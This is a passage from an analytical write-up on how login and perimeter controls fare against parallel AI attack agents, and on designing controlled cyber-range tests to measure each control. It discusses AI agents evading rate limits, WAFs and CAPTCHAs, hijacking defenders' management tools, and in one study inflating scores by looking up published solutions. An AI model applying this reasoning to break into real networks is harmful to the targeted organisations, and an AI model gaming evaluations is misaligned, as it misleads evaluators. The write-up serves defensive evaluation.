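| Possession of a secret | Passkey; token binding | None at the login itself, but more chances to find a way around it | Theft or a flaw |
| Payment for each attempt | CAPTCHA; device attestation | More attempts, at the same price each | A target worth more than the price |
| Harmless-looking content | WAF | More versions of the attack in the same time | A version that the rules miss |

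Rate limits appear in more than one row of the table, so Anthropic's example is too broad. If Northmere Freight allows five guesses an hour at an employee's six-digit code, a thousand agents need as many years to guess it as one agent does. Being able to keep guessing indefinitely doesn't help much if the employee changes jobs, or the company changes its login system, before the agents finish.

Text-message codes aren't purely a source of friction either. ISACA's *Future proof access overcoming authentication weaknesses with AI resistant design* recommends replacing them for sensitive accounts because attackers can steal the codes. Agents can attempt many more thefts by writing to every employee, so Anthropic's conclusion about text codes is probably right, even though the attacker steals the code rather than wearing it down.

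Passkeys and other hard barriers can also fail if the software behind them has a flaw, and models are making flaws cheaper to find. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found ways to log in to web applications without the password or the two-factor code. They withheld the details because the flaws were still unfixed. In a separate search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand runs produced several dozen findings for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

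These searches were easier than an attack on Northmere's login service would be. The model had OpenBSD's source code and could experiment on a private copy. Northmere's service runs only on Northmere's machines, so an agent would have to experiment on the live system, where rate limits and monitoring apply. This friction can protect a hard barrier by making its flaws slower and riskier to find.

An agent can also avoid the guessing that a limit is meant to slow. To attack FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview needed a value with about four billion possibilities. It found a different request that made the server disclose most of the necessary information, which left only a few guesses. A limit strict enough to make four billion guesses impractical would hardly have delayed the attack.

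### A model with several ways in

A determined attacker who fails at the login page can look for a software flaw. If the routes into a company are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them works is

success = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i(1 − b_i))

Here p_i is the chance that route i would work without the control, and b_i is the share of those successes that the control blocks. ∏ denotes the product of the terms for all the routes.

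Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of entering Northmere through a login and a 50% chance through a flaw in its website. The table shows what MFA and a WAF would do. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Controls | Login route | Website route | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| MFA that blocks 99% | 0.6% | 50% | 50% |
| WAF that blocks 90% | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Both | 0.6% | 5% | 6% |
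| Both, against an agent that makes 20 tries at the WAF | 0.6% | 44% | 44% |

In this example, MFA blocks 99% of login attacks but reduces the agent's overall chance of success by only 37%. If an opportunist tried only logins, their chance of success would fall by 99%. The same control can therefore look nearly perfect in an identity provider's records and much weaker in a test where the agent may use any route.

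MFA also helps more when the company has a WAF, because the agent then has no easy alternative. MFA lowers the chance of a break-in by 56 percentage points with the WAF and by 30 without it.

The last row shows how persistence weakens controls that rely on friction. If each version of the attack has an independent 10% chance of passing the WAF, the WAF stops only 12% of attackers who try 20 versions. In practice, versions tend to fail together, so 44% is probably too high. But trying more versions against the WAF doesn't weaken the passkeys on the login page, and this is the core of Anthropic's argument.

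Routes into real companies are not independent either. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting in through the login and an 80% chance through the website. The other half are careful, and the chances are 30% and 20%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but the agent now gets into 71% of companies if they don't use MFA and 50% if they do. MFA prevents fewer break-ins than in the first example because many of the companies with weak logins also have weak websites.

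Better agents can make MFA less useful without defeating it, by getting in more often through other routes. If a stronger model raised the success rate of the website route from 50% to 80%, the overall chance of getting in would be 92% without MFA and 80% with it. MFA would still block 99% of the login attacks, but it would reduce the overall chance of getting in by only 13%.

### More agents make more noise

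Every extra attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that makes staff close every route. If the attempts come one after another, the chance that the attacker succeeds before the alarm is

10% / (10% + 5%) = 67%

However many agents the attacker has, the chance cannot rise above that. Without monitoring, it would approach 100%.

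This calculation assumes that staff act before the next attempt. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond their first foothold, and 27 seconds at the fastest. MalwareTech points out that many organisations need longer than 29 minutes to agree on a response to an alert, so even an instant alarm would not let them respond in time. If a hundred agents start at the same time, most of their attempts may be over before anyone reacts.

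Defenders could let software respond automatically. MalwareTech recommends this for the clearest alerts, such as an attempt to copy passwords from a computer's memory, but it is harder to do for ambiguous ones. Dave Chismon of the NCSC explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that attackers get a clear signal when something works, which makes their work easier to automate. Defensive actions often give no such signal, and a mistaken action can cut off the company's own VPN. An attacker can therefore safely let agents retry thousands of times, while the company may want a person to approve each block.

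Attackers can also avoid detection by working slowly. A security practitioner who helped build monitoring teams at Cisco told TechNadu that alert thresholds and rate limits assumed "the attacker would eventually get loud", and that this assumption is failing. This is one person's opinion, but parallel agents do make slow attacks more practical. A person who waits a day between guesses at one company gets little done, but an operator with a thousand agents can wait at a thousand companies at once. The attack on each company is still slow, which gives that company time to change a leaked password or fix a flaw.

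### Repeated attempts can fail for the same reason

Running ten agents is much less useful if they all fail for the same reason. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. At that rate, ten more runs on the same network would have a 97% chance of at least one success. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run in the AI Security Institute's tests on Zero Energy, and more copies of it might have raised the cost without producing a success.

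Another run may succeed if an agent failed because it missed a clue by chance, but every run will fail if the network has no weakness that the model can exploit. A 30% success rate averaged over many companies could mean that every company falls three times in ten, or that three companies in ten always fall and the rest never do. Ten attempts on each company would succeed at least once at 97% of companies in the first case, but at only 30% in the second.

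Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. ARTEX's agents are designed to share their findings. If Northmere removed an intruder but left the stolen passwords unchanged, the next agent could start from a better position than the first.

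### Softer victims elsewhere

MalwareTech also argues that most criminals take the easiest path and give up when good defences block it. On this view, a control can protect a company even if a determined agent could get past it. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, so thieves should still prefer easy money.

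But attackers move on mainly because their effort is limited. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies have no MFA, and a criminal has the capacity to attack only 100. The criminal can pick all 100 from the companies without MFA. If agents let the criminal attack all 1,000, the companies with MFA get attacked too. They keep whatever protection MFA gives against that attack, but lose the extra safety of being skipped.

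Other parts of MalwareTech's case are already out of date. MalwareTech wrote in September that most attackers had not adopted generative AI, and Martin wrote that month that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of new patches. By late November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September. MalwareTech also treats Mythos Preview's seven failures in ten on an undefended network as a reason for doubt, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded in all its runs on a much better defended one.

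A spy who wants one particular company's research can't switch to an easier target, so friction has to make the attack too slow or too expensive to be worth continuing.

### What an attack costs and what each control adds

Estimates of the cost of an AI attack vary widely. MalwareTech puts one Mythos Preview attempt on The Last Ones at $2,500 to $12,500, which it gets by multiplying 100 million tokens by the list price. That comes to about $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and MalwareTech concludes that a criminal could hire several people for that money. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the AI Security Institute reported that a range run of the same length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

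Mythos Preview is a more expensive model than these, but that probably explains only part of the gap. An agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and AI companies usually charge far less for repeated text. The list-price estimate appears to leave out that discount. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy also suggests that the estimate overstates what current attacks cost.

The table sets the added cost of several controls at Northmere against that $168. The login rows assume 800 guesses.

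| Control | What the attacker needs | Added cost | Compared with a $168 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP blocking | Residential proxies | $0.06 to $0.32 | Less than 0.2% |
| CAPTCHA at every login | Solved puzzles | About $66 | 39% |
| Ten logins a day per device | 80 used phones, to finish in one day | $8,000 | 48 times |
| WAF | A new bypass | Up to $50,000, at the price Vercel paid | About 300 times |
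| Account lockout | Time | Days or weeks, depending on the passwords | No price |
| Passkeys | Theft, or a flaw in the login system | Unknown | Unknown |

Suppose a successful attack on Northmere is worth $100,000 to a criminal. An attack pays on average when

chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attack

With proxies and CAPTCHAs, an attack costs about $234 and is profitable if it succeeds more than 0.23% of the time. If the attacker also has to buy the phones, the break-even success rate rises to 8.2%. If a shopping account is worth $20, a cost of even $1 per attempt would deter a thief who succeeds less than one time in twenty.

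As model prices fall, a control that requires phones or calendar time should keep its value better than one that makes an agent do more work. The CAPTCHA figure assumes tokens at $2.30 per million. At about 1.2 cents per million, the price implied by DeepSeek V4-Pro's range run, the same puzzles would cost 34 cents if that model solved them as often as GPT-5.5 did, while the phones would still cost $8,000. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek V4-Pro can solve them that often, although a small open model did well on *CaptchaArena* after training.

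These prices are also per run, and a run may accomplish nothing. If DeepSeek V4-Pro succeeded once in a thousand runs, each success would cost $1,190, more than with a model that cost $168 per run and always succeeded. The institute's ranges had no active defenders, so the prices exclude the accounts and servers an attacker would lose when somebody noticed the attack. They also exclude the operator's time and the risk of arrest.

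The comparison also omits the burden the controls place on Northmere. A CAPTCHA that adds 8 cents to the cost of each attacker's guess also delays every employee who logs in. ISACA advises companies to plan how employees will recover lost security keys before introducing the keys. A slow recovery process would keep employees from working.

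## How to build these controls into a test and measure their effect

The entry rates used so far for Northmere Freight are invented, because published range tests haven't measured them. Measuring them requires an ablation, which switches one control on or off and leaves everything else unchanged. Researchers have run AI attackers against defended and undefended copies of the same network, but the defenders were AI agents that changed many things at once. A basic ablation of one control would cost roughly $6,000 to $8,000 in model use, so the main obstacle is building a network in which the control works.

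### Experiments with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* comes closest to an ablation on whole networks. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked the same networks with and without AI defenders protecting them. The defenders ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own machines. On two of the networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags, which are hidden strings that prove access to a machine.

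| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The study's headline result is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range excludes the middle column, where the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags.

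The zeros also need a caveat, because the defenders on the larger network set firewall rules that made every server unreachable, so staff and customers could not have used them either. Switching everything off will always stop an attacker, so a test has to check that genuine users can still work.

In one run on the larger network, the attacker collected 21 flags against a defended machine, one more than with no defender. The defender presumably did not help the attacker, so a difference of one flag is probably due to chance. In another run, the defender protected a database that the attacker never reached, and the score did not change.

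The researchers also used two professional training ranges. On a military one, an Opus 4.6 defender cut the number of compromised machines from 16 to zero. On a company network, it cut the number by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. With alias2-mini defending the company network, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The defenders could change passwords, restrict remote logins and block traffic in the same session, so these results do not show how much any single measure contributed.

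*Synthetic APTs* used the same two kinds of range for 20 experiments in June 2026. Opus 4.6 imitated five hacking groups, each against two defender models on both networks. It compromised the company network all ten times, taking 2 to 12 machines, and never got far on the military one. Every experiment had a defender, so the study cannot show how much defending helped. The two networks also differed in many ways. Without a defender, an AI attacker had needed about 48 hours in total to take over the military network and four hours for the company one. Each of these experiments lasted about six hours. The researchers doubt that more time would have changed the results, because the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating scans well before the end.

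Adding a control to a range can give the agent something new to attack. In eight of the ten company-network experiments, the attackers took over the defenders' software for managing computers and used it to issue commands. An identity provider would be an especially valuable target, because whoever administers it can usually change how every employee logs in.

The third study, *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026), used eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial endpoint protection product. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration tester sold by Prinos and Brush's employer, Horizon3.ai. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, chose the protection settings.

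The most useful lesson from Prinos and Brush is that one run can distort the results of the next. Alerts from earlier runs built up in Microsoft's cloud until the product rated the machines as high risk and automatically shut the attacker out, so several consecutive runs produced almost no data. A researcher who had just switched on a new setting could easily have concluded that the setting stopped the attacker. Prinos and Brush now clear the alerts and risk scores after every experiment, although they still have to release blocked user accounts by hand. A cloud login service that scores risk could also carry its scores over from one run to the next.

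None of these three studies isolates the effect of MFA, conditional access, lockout, a rate limit or a WAF. *Optional Traps* (2026) gets closer to isolating an access control, but on a single simulated records service. An AI agent tries to export records, which requires a valid key. In the baseline, the service leaks the key through a debugging page. In other conditions, a gateway closes the leak and adds defences, including one that cuts off only the client that triggered an alert, even if that client holds a valid key. The study caps the agent's requests, tokens and time, and judges success from the service's own records. The same design would also work for testing lockout or MFA on a larger network.

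### A network with working login and perimeter controls

The table describes a version of Northmere that a builder could run offline. Most of its parts are ordinary software. Keycloak, for example, is a free identity provider that runs on a company's own servers and supports second factors, passkeys and lockout.

| Part | Setting | What an offline copy lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | MFA and a managed laptop required for every login, except at one forgotten portal | Risk scores that a cloud vendor bases on other customers' logins |
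| Staff | 400 simulated employees who hold second factors and sometimes approve a false login | Human judgement |
| Account lockout | Microsoft's recommended Windows setting: 10 failures in 10 minutes, then locked for 10 minutes | Little |
| Rate limits | Separate limits per account and per address | A standard default to copy |
| WAF | The free Core Rule Set, in blocking mode, with the version fixed | Vendor staff who write new rules during an attack |
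| Address reputation | A pool of addresses with assigned scores, which the agent pays to use | Real histories |

The simulated staff are the hardest part to get right. Google's 2018 figures for push approvals suggest two error rates, 1% for bulk phishing and 10% for targeted attacks. If an agent has 20 employees' passwords and sends each employee one false request, its chance of getting at least one approval is 18% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one. That gap could easily be larger than the gap between two models. Evaluators should run the test at both rates, publish the rates, and script the employees' responses so that every model faces the same staff.

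Lockout is easy to build but slow to test, because the agent has to wait in real time. A builder could let the agent skip a wait by moving the network's clocks forward. All the clocks would have to move together, since the expiry of both session tokens and lockouts depends on the time.

The router error in Zero Energy shows why builders should test the controls from the agent's starting machine before each run. A short script could have detected that error by trying to connect to a domain controller. The script should also try a login without a second factor, an eleventh wrong password and a well-known web attack, and the network should refuse all of them. The script should then be able to log in as an ordinary employee. After the run, builders have to reset failed-login counts, session tokens and risk scores along with the machines.

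Connecting the range to a live service such as Entra ID would make conditional access more realistic, but it would bring back the risks that led the AI Security Institute to restrict internet access and add live monitoring to its cyber tests. Internet access can also make scores unreliable. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one team of agents appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags on a public practice network, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14.

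A safer compromise is to send a large set of test logins to the live service with no AI attacker involved, record which ones it refuses, and write fixed rules for the offline range that reproduce those decisions. The rules would go out of date, but every model would be tested against the same ones.

### Separate outside and inside starts

AISI plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from agents that already have a foothold inside it. This would let evaluators tell whether a control keeps agents out or hinders them after they get in.

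The two scores are hard to combine because the foothold evaluators supply may differ from the ones agents gain by breaking in. Suppose agents get into Northmere in 50% of outside runs and take over the network in 80% of inside runs. Multiplying these rates gives an expected takeover in 40% of outside runs. If only 25% end in a takeover, the agents that broke in had worse positions than the one evaluators supplied, perhaps a web server with few privileges instead of an employee's laptop. Evaluators should therefore let outside runs continue after the break-in.

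### How many runs a comparison needs

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100%. The lower end is the success rate at which twelve successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

If a control reduced the model's true success rate from 100% to 85%, the model would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in seven.

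Many published tests use ten runs per model, which is enough to detect only very large effects. NIST reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven. If adding MFA lowered a model's score from six in ten to one in ten, Fisher's exact test would put the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance at 5.7%. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, even though MFA appeared to stop five out of six otherwise successful attacks.

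*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents rather than networks, uses 20 repetitions per condition and gives a 95% interval for each rate. Even with 20 runs, ten successes are consistent with a true rate from 30% to 70%.

To plan a comparison, evaluators choose the smallest effect they want to detect. If p₁ is the success rate without the control and p₂ the rate with it, a common approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

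n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 90% to 50%, the formula gives 17 runs. This approximation gives too few runs when samples are small, and Fisher's exact test requires about 25. The table assumes $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

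| Fall in success rate | Runs per condition, approximation | Runs per condition, exact test | Model cost for both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 17 | About 25 | $5,700 to $8,400 |
| 90% to 70% | 59 | About 72 | $19,800 to $24,200 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 | About 219 | $66,200 to $73,600 |

These costs exclude building the network, which took five months for Zero Energy. They are also slightly low, because a failed run usually continues until it reaches its limit. At Zero Energy's price per token, a run that used 100 million tokens would cost about $230. Cheaper models would greatly reduce the bill, but testers cannot measure how much a control helps with a model that rarely succeeds without it. GPT-5.6 Sol would be useless for an ablation on Zero Energy, since it already fails every time.

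More runs on one network give a more precise answer about that network only. The same attacker won all ten experiments on one range in *Synthetic APTs* and none on the other, so ten further runs on either would have added little about companies in general. The usual correction is

effective runs = runs / [1 + (runs per network − 1) × ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the results on one network are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs on each network and ρ at 0.5, each set of ten is worth about 1.8 independent runs. Evaluators would do better to build several variants of Northmere, with the forgotten portal and the software flaws in different places, and run each variant with the control on and off. Comparing the two conditions within each variant removes much of the difference between networks.

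### Testing six controls together

Six controls that can each be on or off have 64 combinations. Testing them all at 17 runs each would take 1,088 runs and cost about $183,000. Finer settings produce far more combinations. Prinos and Brush calculate that 100 on-off settings in Microsoft's endpoint product would have more than 10³⁰.

Evaluators could instead compare a network without controls to six networks with one control each. That takes 119 runs and costs about $20,000, but it doesn't measure how the controls work together. In the earlier example with two ways into Northmere, MFA cut the agent's chance of getting in by 30 percentage points without a WAF and by 56 points with one. Testing MFA alone would have shown only the 30-point effect.

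A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. With three controls, four of the eight combinations are enough to estimate each control's average effect:

| Version of the network | MFA | Lockout | WAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | Off | Off |
| B | Off | On | Off |
| C | Off | Off | On |
| D | On | On | On |

Each control is on in two versions and off in the other two. To estimate the effect of MFA, evaluators compare the average result of A and D with that of B and C. Lockout is on in one version of each pair, and so is the WAF, so their separate effects cancel out. Every run provides evidence about all three controls.

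The drawback of this saving is that if MFA and lockout are more effective together than their separate effects suggest, the extra benefit appears in version D and looks like an effect of the WAF. Standard designs for six controls reduce this problem by using 16 of the 64 possible combinations. The extra effect of two controls working together then can't distort the estimate for a single control, although the design still can't separate the extra effects of some pairs from one another. Running each combination three times takes 48 runs, 24 with any given control and 24 without it, and costs about $8,100. That is roughly enough to detect an average effect of 40 percentage points.

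The average effect can also be misleading. For the two ways into Northmere, MFA's average effect would be a cut of 43 points, which is wrong both for companies with a WAF and for those without. A sensible second stage would test all four combinations of MFA and the WAF. It would need many more runs, because detecting that two controls reinforce each other takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

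*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. It tests attacks on AI applications at four levels of defence: none, a filter that refuses harmful prompts, a group of limits that includes a rate limit per IP address, and both together. But the last level also adds a login check and removes passwords from the output, so these extra measures may be the reason if it does better than expected.

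Evaluators should first make a few runs with every control off and a few with every control on. If the agent succeeds in every run or fails in every run, they would learn almost nothing from a larger experiment on success rates.

### What to record besides success

A control can make an attack much harder without changing the success rate, so testers should also record what the agent did in each run and how much the run cost.

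| Measure | Example of what it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Time to success | A rate limit doubles the time but stops nobody |
| Tokens and money | CAPTCHAs raise the cost of each attempt |
| Requests sent | The agent never came near the rate limit |
| Lockouts triggered | The agent guessed passwords and lockout interrupted it |
| Alerts raised | Staff would have had hours to respond |
| Route taken | With MFA on, the agent switched from the login page to a website flaw |
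| Genuine logins refused | The control also kept employees out |

A run that reaches its time limit has no finishing time, so if evaluators average only the successful runs, a control that stops all the slow attacks will seem to make attackers faster. Plotting the share of all runs that have succeeded by each hour is better because it includes the failures. The plot would also show how much the success rate depends on the time limit. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished on Zero Energy, but its median time was 42.6 hours, so it would have failed more than half of those runs under a 24-hour limit.

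Alerts let evaluators estimate the effect of a security team without employing one. If a run raised its first serious alert after two hours and succeeded after ten, a team that responded within eight hours of that alert could have stopped it. The estimate is rough because an agent that noticed a response might change its approach.

Before the first run, evaluators also need to set a rule for discarding runs. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, eight of ten runs with Claude Opus 4.5 on one network ended early because of dropped connections and stalled tools. An agent whose address a WAF has blocked can look much like one whose connection failed. If evaluators discarded the blocked runs as technical faults, they would remove the cases in which the WAF worked.

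### Whether added controls hide a model's skill

Evaluators may object that a test with strong controls measures the network instead of the model. If an agent fails at a passkey login, the test can't show whether it could have taken over the network behind the login. A government that relied on that score could miss a dangerous skill until somebody bypassed the passkey. This is a good reason to keep the undefended condition, which gives earlier warning of new abilities.

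But a model's score in the undefended condition is poor evidence of whether it can attack hardened targets, and some safety judgments depend on that ability. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber risk partly by whether a model can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. When OpenAI published its preliminary tests of Astra, it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

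Reporting results for both conditions answers the objection. Suppose two models each take over Northmere in 90% of runs with the controls off. With the controls on, one succeeds in 80% of runs and the other in 10%. The models would look equal from the first score alone, and the weaker one might seem to have little skill from the second alone. Together, the scores show that both models can exploit a network once they are in, but only one can reliably get past its defences.

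According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones but failed every run on Zero Energy. Zero Energy's defences may have caused some of this drop, but the two networks also differ in size, layout, planted weaknesses and goal, so nobody can tell how much. Running the model on the same network with the controls off and then on would measure their effect.
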